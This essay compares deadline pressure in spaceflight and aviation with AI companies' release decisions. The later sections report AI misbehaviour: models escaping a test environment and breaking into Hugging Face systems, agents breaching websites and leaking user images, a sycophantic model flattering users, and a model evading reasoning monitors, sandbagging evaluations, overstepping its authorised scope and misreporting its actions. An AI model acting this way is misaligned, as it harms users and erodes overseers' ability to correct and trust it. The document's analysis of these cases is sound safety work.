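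The schedule also has to leave time to fix the problems that checks reveal. If a spot check on the last afternoon shows that an AI grader has been marking harmful answers as refusals, the team needs to correct the grader, run it again and read the newly flagged answers. If the report is due that evening, the team can only add a warning.

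## How a launch date sways a group: spaceflight and aviation

When a warning arrives the evening before a launch, the group has already agreed on the date, which can affect how they treat the warning even if nobody is frightened or hurrying. Launching has become the default, so only stopping requires a new decision, and anyone who objects has to prove that something is wrong. The group explains away weak signs of trouble one at a time, because no single sign is enough to stop the launch. Eventually the objectors give up, and the others take their silence for agreement.

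Psychologists who study pilots use the term plan continuation bias for carrying on with a plan after the evidence has turned against it, most often near its completion. In *Cognitive and Contextual Factors in Aviation Accidents*, Orasanu, Martin and Davison (2001) examined decision errors in airline accidents where US investigators had found fault with the crew, and found that this kind was the most common. They attributed much of this bias to ambiguity. Conditions usually worsen gradually, and no single cue is clear enough to make a crew drop a plan that was sensible when they made it.

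### The night before Challenger

NASA called off the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 27 January 1986 because of high cross winds, and set the next attempt for 9:38 the following morning. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) by then. The cold worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster, and cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap. The engineers met at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time and had roughly six hours to prepare their case.

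Much of the following account comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., NASA manager Judson Lovingood understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. Stanley Reinartz, another NASA manager on the same call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

The main conference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, a large amount of soot had blown past the seals. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, replied that the colder flight had much more soot. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly could not, and said that Thiokol's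 engineers had been trying to get better data on the rubber since October.

The group compared only the flights on which seals were damaged. The commission later added the flights on which the seals were undamaged. The table omits one flight because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect their seals.

| O-ring temperature | Flights with heat damage or soot | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
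| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. It also doesn't show what would happen at 26°F, which was far colder than any earlier flight. Still, the pattern across all the flights is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two sooty boosters, and finding it required no new tests.

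Haste may partly explain the omission. Lund recalled that the engineers were still making some charts while sending others to NASA. But neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis in the previous year, when they had plenty of time.

### How the engineers' "no" became a "yes"

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, though by his own account he was appalled by some of its reasoning. He added that NASA should not launch against the contractor's advice.

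Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and each stopped when he realised that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

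Lund later explained the change of mind to the commission. Thiokol was used to defending its claim that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, because most had worked before.

Moving the burden of proof changes what a group decides when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose everyone in a meeting puts the chance of disaster at 20%. Under the 1% bar from the earlier example, where a missed danger was far worse than a false alarm, they should stop. If the objectors must instead show that disaster is 95% likely, the launch goes ahead, even though everyone's estimate is still 20%.

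Senior managers also heard little or nothing of the objections. At 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to say that rough seas might delay the ships that recovered the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the seals, which he considered resolved at his own level. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed. Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

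Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### How a known fault came to seem normal

The people at the meeting were so receptive to reassurance partly because NASA had been flying with damaged seals for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), named this process the normalisation of deviance. A group sees something unexpected, studies it, decides it is acceptable and carries on. When no disaster follows, the group comes to expect it, and the next deviation has to be larger to cause concern.

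The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. According to the Rogers Commission, as damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985 NASA put a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials in charge of the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The paperwork certifying Challenger as ready was several inches thick but did not mention the problem.

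Plan continuation bias can develop within minutes, while normalisation of deviance builds up over many decisions. The two can reinforce each other, because a long record of taking a risk without consequences gives a hurried group a respectable reason to continue, as Mulloy's 24 successful flights did.

Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the seals were safe, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan had chosen the case expecting to find misconduct. In Vaughan's account, the managers challenged Thiokol's argument as they would any other, and it was weak by their usual standards. Schedule pressure still mattered, but it had become so ordinary that it influenced what seemed reasonable without anyone consciously weighing it against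 safety.

Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, and Lund and Mason remembered the managers' private discussion as calm and rational. But these witnesses had reputations to protect after seven deaths. Boisjoly thought the managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. Witnesses also disagreed about basic facts. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had been told to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied. Nobody can use evidence like this to reconstruct what the managers privately weighed. If Vaughan is right, asking people whether they traded safety for speed would not reveal the problem, because they could honestly say no.

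### Columbia and the space station deadline

Something similar happened before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it.

The pressure came from NASA's promise to deliver a connecting module called Node 2 to the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Headquarters distributed a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) called the deadline an "artificial requirement". The World Socialist Web Site (2003) quotes another passage, in which the board wrote that the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA "on probation", and that managers "brushed aside" suggestions that the date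 would be hard to meet.

Insulating foam often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the spacecraft. NASA had grown used to this, as it had to the O-ring fault, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece came off during another shuttle's launch. Managers did not classify the event as one they had to resolve before flying again, and the board suspected that the schedule had influenced this decision.

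On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the accident investigation board later traced three requests for images, none of which succeeded. Managers asked whether the images were a firm requirement, but the engineers could not prove that the wing was badly damaged without them. One engineer wrote an email strongly criticising the decision not to pursue them, but never sent it. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

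The images could have helped save the crew. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether another shuttle could have rescued them. It found that a rescue would have been very risky but possibly feasible if managers had recognised the damage early enough.

The deadline's role is less certain in the managers' refusal to obtain images than in their handling of the earlier foam strike. They mostly seem to have believed that foam could not do serious harm and that the crew could do little about it anyway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described their decisions as overconfident and often bureaucratic, and those faults could have led to the same refusal without a deadline. The Board also held NASA's whole organisational system responsible for both accidents, rather than any single cause.

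### Starliner, which came back empty

NASA made the opposite decision about Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the crew temporarily could not fully control it. They docked after recovering four of the five. On 24 August, NASA decided that Starliner was too risky to bring its two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, home. It returned empty in September, and they came back the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

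The same group had made a much worse decision before the launch, according to NASA's later investigation. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had created "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". A date that keeps slipping may therefore be worse than a single distant one, because the launch is always a few months off and people never get the slack of a long delay.

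Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Isaacman wrote that the investigations of those flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as unexplained. NASA then launched the crew without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat they would face. Even after the difficult docking, Boeing's programme manager told reporters that the faults were "pretty small issues", SpaceNews reported.

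During the summer, NASA had to decide how to bring the astronauts home. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's safety advisory panel, described two approaches (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Managers could try to prove Starliner safe, or they could plan on another spacecraft unless engineers showed that the failures would not recur. Precourt thought the second approach was right, but many people involved believed NASA was following the first.

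Some people told investigators they felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. One compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill". Technical teams said they lacked time to evaluate the data. Because the management meetings had no published agenda, people attended all of them in case the decision on the crew's return was made at one of them, which must have left even less time for analysis.

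The objectors kept speaking up, however, and their view prevailed. Supercluster's *Astronauts Will Return Home on Dragon After Starliner Mission Fails* reports that NASA's senior officials were unanimous and that Bill Nelson, then the administrator, cited the lessons of Challenger and Columbia. SpacePolicyOnline reported that the officials NASA consulted included technical authorities independent of the Starliner programme.

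Memory of the earlier disasters may have helped NASA decide against bringing the crew home on Starliner, but the situation also helped. The astronauts were safe on the station, and the teams had more than two months to run tests, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one night before the Challenger launch. The decision embarrassed Boeing and the programme's managers, but another capsule could bring the crew home.

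NASA has since tried working without a fixed date. Isaacman said the agency did not want to keep setting "endless target launch dates" that it could not meet. In June 2026, the next Starliner flight, which was to be uncrewed, was still unscheduled and might be up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

### Airline pilots who land anyway

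Spaceflight offers only a handful of cases, and most of the well-studied ones went wrong, whereas airlines record millions of landings, including the safe ones.

An airliner coming in to land should be at the right speed, on the right path and ready for touchdown by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the runway. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and most airlines' rules require the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. According to the final report of the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), about 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those.

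The project also surveyed pilots about unstable approaches they had continued or abandoned. Those who had continued saw less risk and were more likely to think the limits were unrealistic. They had talked less with the other pilot about whether to go around, and were less likely to think their airline would disapprove of landing. Many airline managers did little about crews who broke the rule, so few pilots had reason to expect a reprimand.

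The pilots' answers fit the pattern of the NASA cases. Landing is the default, and a pilot who wants to go around has to speak up with less than a minute left. Almost every unstable approach also ends safely, so each one makes the next seem more normal. But the pilots gave their reasons afterwards, and those who had landed without trouble could easily have remembered the risk as small.

The figures also do not measure how many landings were mistakes. A crew that is slightly too fast at 1,000 feet, returns to normal speed by 800 and lands has broken the rule, but may have judged the danger correctly, since going around has its own risks. The figures do not isolate time pressure either, because a crew may continue out of habit or confidence rather than because the flight is late. A researcher could separate these causes by comparing how often crews go around on late and punctual flights, after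 allowing for weather, airport and fuel.

### How often a date changes the decision

These cases don't show how often deadlines turn a "no" into a "yes". Accident investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they find the pressure that came before it but rarely look for the same pressure before successful flights. The shuttle flew 113 missions up to and including Columbia's last, and 111 of them came back. If schedule pressure was as constant as the two inquiries describe, it must have been present on many of those 111. To estimate how much it raised the risk, someone would have to rate the pressure before every flight without knowing the outcome, and also count the bad decisions that happened to do no harm.

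NASA's managers also called off launches under pressure. They postponed Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, less than a day before they accepted the risk from the cold. The shuttle's launch rules set a limit for wind but not for the temperature of the booster joints. A launch date may well influence a group most when nobody has agreed in advance what would stop the launch, although two decisions about one shuttle can't establish that.

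Knowing the outcome also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Verdicts can change a lot even when the outcome does not, as the Starliner case shows. In August 2024, PBS's *NASA decides 2 astronauts will stay in space until 2025* contrasted NASA's open debate with the stifled dissent before the 1986 and 2003 shuttle disasters. Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* reported that the safety panel's next annual report praised the agency's handling of the mission. By December 2025 the same panel was criticising months of confusion over who had the authority to decide. In February 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap.

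New evidence explains part of that change, since investigators had interviewed 66 people by then. But NASA also had a new administrator, who was judging decisions made under a predecessor and had flown twice in a rival capsule built by SpaceX. The interviews are good evidence that people felt pressure and found it hard to dissent, but weaker evidence that NASA would have postponed the launch if it had set fewer dates.

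People also tend to reduce an accident to a single lesson when they apply it to another field. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) warns against rushed AI evaluation by citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which it blames partly on rushed certification. That was one cause, but the aircraft also had flight-control software that could push the nose down on a faulty reading from a single sensor. A longer certification would have helped only if somebody had used the time to examine that software.

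The effect of the burden of proof carries over best to AI releases, because it depends on the decision rule and not on rockets. A company that requires danger to be ruled out before release can drift in a single meeting into requiring proof of danger, as Thiokol did, even if its written policy stays the same.

Normalisation of deviance is harder to recognise in AI. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored just above the rule-out limit on one of Anthropic's sets of research tasks, and the company relied on other evidence both times. As with the O-ring waivers, the limit was no longer decisive once it had been passed. An important difference is that Anthropic published the scores and explained its reasoning, while NASA's top officials never heard of the waivers. A test can also become too easy to be informative, so repeatedly passing a limit doesn't prove that standards have drifted.

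NASA recovered the boosters from almost every flight and could inspect their seals. An AI company learns much less from a release in which nothing visibly goes wrong. But it can restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, whereas no one could recall a shuttle after lift-off. That makes some mistakes less harmful, but it also gives people in a release meeting an easy reason to release now and fix any problems later.

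## Go/no-go decisions at AI companies

An AI company can regret releasing a model for different reasons, although people outside the company often blame the rush to launch. The company may have had too little time to find the fault. It may have had enough evidence to stop but released the model anyway because it wanted the revenue, users or publicity. Or its tests may have been incapable of finding the fault, however long they ran. Extra time by itself helps only in the first case.

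OpenAI's record helps distinguish these explanations because it includes a launch that staff called rushed, a release the company reversed, two delays and a cancellation. Most of the public information comes from OpenAI's own posts and from unnamed insiders, and nobody has investigated these decisions as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission investigated Challenger.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, on a date its leaders had set. The launch was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. The framework allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or below with safeguards in place (OpenAI, *GPT‑4o System Card*, 2024).

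In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One insider said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. Knowing the schedule would be tight, the team member had agreed a fallback plan in April with leaders including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start. The team member thought a week was enough for the tests, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", acknowledged the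 launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

OpenAI also wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o. That is consistent with the story, because the single week covered only the framework's evaluations and the outside red-teaming had begun earlier.

Time was clearly short, but there is no evidence that this changed the result. Employees had expected the model to pass, and none of the insiders said the tests had missed a danger. The lack of time may have affected interpretation more than testing, because a team can rehearse running a test but not interpreting results it hasn't seen. The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

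The party is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it sounds, since people often plan celebrations before they know the outcome. But it does suggest that launching had become the default, which is when plan continuation bias is most likely. The fallback plan meant OpenAI could keep its launch date whatever the tests found, but it also made the newest version much easier to reject, just as the SpaceX capsule made it easier for NASA's managers to reject Starliner.

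### The update that "felt" slightly off

A year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rollout, which began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

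Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model to catch problems the metrics miss, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but OpenAI had no launch test for it and hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for it. The company considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

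OpenAI's account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update mentions no deadline. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that the company released the update prematurely, but its evidence is mostly about missing tests and discounted warnings, and an extra week might not have fixed either problem. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* also blames the lack of a sycophancy test and examines what one would have shown.

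The tests OpenAI did run were poorly suited to finding this fault. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also used such ratings, among other measures. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in those tests too. Running the A/B test for another month might only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result.

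Yet the testers, much like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, had a concern they couldn't quantify. The evidence for launching was that customers liked the product, which makes it hard to separate a commercial motive from an honest mistake.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It had previously used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

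### An open-weight model that OpenAI could not take back

OpenAI was able to reverse the GPT-4o update within days because it ran the model on its own computers. It can't do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). In the model card for the two open-weight models it released in 2025, OpenAI warned that attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals, and that it would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

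On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch of the company's open-weight model, planned for the following week. Altman said that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it didn't know how long this would take. He gave the reason that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reports. Aidan Clark, who led the project, made the same point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

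Altman's announcement didn't mention any worrying result, so it doesn't show whether the existing tests had missed something or the company just wanted to be more certain.

The delay may also have had a commercial motive. Samaa TV reported that on the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, an open model that reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI was already under pressure from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, whose success had led Altman to admit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, 2025). A rival's launch could make a company hurry, or make it hold back a model that might compare badly. No public evidence shows that Kimi K2 had either effect, and the delay can be explained without it, because OpenAI could not have undone the release.

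### The slowdown before GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it tightened security.

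In early August, after internal tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted one on 28 August under stricter security requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released it two days later, but let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities.

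By then OpenAI had tested the new safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they are better at showing whether Astra repeats a known failure than whether it has a new one.

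After the tests found this danger, OpenAI gave itself more time to deal with it. It had not announced a release date, so the delay broke no public promise. Financial concerns could have favored either releasing or delaying. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which made a delay costly, but another break-in would have been costly too. OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended its shorter testing times in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause.

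OpenAI launched Astra despite a second problem, which it disclosed on release day. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. But OpenAI's safety overview gives no minimum level of monitorability for a release. OpenAI had delayed Astra by weeks over the first problem, which did have a written threshold, but it responded to this one with a warning and a promise of further research.

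### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. According to *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new flagship model would have been especially welcome.

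Saachi Jain, who had become head of safety systems, said the reason was that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain also said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much overstepping was acceptable, and it did not publicly say what it had decided.

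In this case the tests found the fault before the planned release. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The result is consistent with that promise, but nobody has publicly reported that the promise led to this decision.

OpenAI was probably under less commercial pressure than usual to release its next Astra model, because customers had only just got GPT-6 Astra. It had also recently admitted that agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Releasing a model that overstepped its instructions more often would have been a commercial risk as well as a safety risk, so this case can't show what OpenAI would do if its commercial interests conflicted with safety.

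The outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the cancellation. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and warned that training a model to pass the test that exposed a problem may not fix the problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

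### What made it possible to stop

The table compares the conditions behind each decision. An "available alternative" is a product the company could keep offering if it held the new one back.

| Decision | Relevant written rule | Recent incident | Available alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch GPT-4o | Maximum risk score after safeguards | None reported | An earlier, tested version |
| Launch the GPT-4o update | None for sycophancy | None reported | The existing GPT-4o |
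| Delay the open-weight model | No specific rule cited | None reported | OpenAI's hosted models |
| Delay GPT-6 Astra | Critical cybersecurity threshold | Hugging Face break-in | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | A safety bar, with no published level | Several breaches | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had an alternative in all five cases, so having one is not enough to make a company stop. Both 2026 decisions followed serious incidents and involved some kind of safety bar, so it is impossible to tell whether the incidents or the bar mattered more. The Astra slowdown is the best evidence for a written threshold, because OpenAI slowed down when it could not rule out the danger. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, recommended launching Challenger when their engineers could not prove that it was unsafe.

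In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, even though Anthropic, its main rival, had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But five decisions at one company are a small sample, and probably a flattering one, because a company has more reason to announce that it stopped a release than to reveal that it nearly stopped one.

### When a rival releases first

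Exceptions can weaken a written threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Some also take competitors into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

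Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. In its revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

The argument has some force. The earlier 1% bar assumed that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a rival has released a comparable model and 90% of the harm would now happen anyway, holding back a dangerous model prevents only 9.9 times the harm of a false alarm, and the bar rises to 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. If a false alarm is also twice as bad because customers would switch to the rival during the delay, the bar rises to about 17%. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous would now pass, even though the evidence about it hasn't changed.

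That calculation works better for misuse than for models that act against instructions. An attacker who can't use one company's model may use another's. But if a company's agents break into a hospital's computers, the break-in does the same harm whether or not a rival's agents are equally reckless.

The 90% figure is also a guess, which staff would have to make soon after the rival's launch, about a system they can't fully inspect, when their employer would benefit from a high estimate. If two companies each treated the other's release as a reason to relax, both could end up with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the competitor is meant to prevent this, but comparing two companies' safeguards quickly is also difficult. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause in any of the five decisions.

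*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what the companies would do. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every other company's best practices would still score only 54%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that newer frameworks were fuller but sometimes still did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

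### Whether companies act on outside findings

Outside testers could make up for some of this vagueness if companies act on what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies do. It collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings. It classified 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 met its criteria for a significant risk.

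For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the paper found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a change, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazard findings in some way, but only one led to binding action.

The 86% of warnings counted as unanswered may include some that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a fault quietly or without naming the tester would count as not having responded. Some of the findings also appeared after the model was public, too late to influence the decision to release it. The study is much stronger evidence that outsiders usually can't check whether a warning had any effect than that companies ignored the warnings.

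The study also doesn't directly test the effect of deadlines. If short windows were the main reason for inaction, companies should respond more often to findings that reach them early. SecureBio's early warning about GPT-6.2 Astra fits that pattern. To test this properly, researchers would need to know when each company first heard of each finding, and evaluation reports often omit that date.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

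By late 2026, some employees had begun to doubt that any amount of testing would be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

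An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their technical concern that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for monitors has better support, because OpenAI had published similar, milder findings about GPT-6 Astra.

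If a model can recognise a test and conceal what it is doing, a longer evaluation may only produce more reassuring results. Extra weeks would help if researchers used them to develop better tests. Freedman told Axios that how long and how much the companies slowed down would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

Decisions made before a launch can also go wrong. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and one of the models involved had never been released. OpenAI has since required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. Companies rarely announce when internal use begins, so outsiders are even less likely to find out whether anyone rushed that decision.

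## Procedures that give evaluators more time

A company or regulator can give evaluators more time by setting a minimum number of days for testing, starting the tests earlier or releasing the model in stages. AI companies have used most of these procedures for only a year or two, and nobody has compared how many dangers testers miss with and without them. The evidence is mainly about whether companies follow the procedures, and how they could do so without actually giving testers more time.

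### Minimum windows

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains the best-known minimum evaluation time. Its Appendix 3.4, as miclchen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks" (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) and for most ways of testing a model. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the conditions outside testers need, also describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems".

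Neither sentence sets a firm legal minimum. AEF-1 has no legal force, and the code is voluntary. The code's phrase "appropriate for most" also lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others have to show this some other way. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but a 15-day evaluation isn't automatically a breach.

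Most of the testing windows on record since the code appeared have been shorter than 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it worked on for three of the four weeks before release, and miclchen found it unclear whether METR still had access on release day. The other outside testers whose windows are public had between three and 15 working days. Anthropic described the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as arranged at "fairly short notice".

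This doesn't prove that any company broke the code, because the list covers only outside testers, one organisation at a time. A developer whose own staff had tested a model for two months could reasonably say that it had allowed enough time.

A developer could also meet the minimum without giving testers 20 useful days. It could hand over an early checkpoint on the first day and the near-final model on the eighteenth, or limit how many queries testers can run. It could also avoid the minimum by calling a new model an update, since AEF-1 recommends 20 days only for substantially novel systems. That exception is sometimes justified, as it probably was for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the developer has an incentive to use it often.

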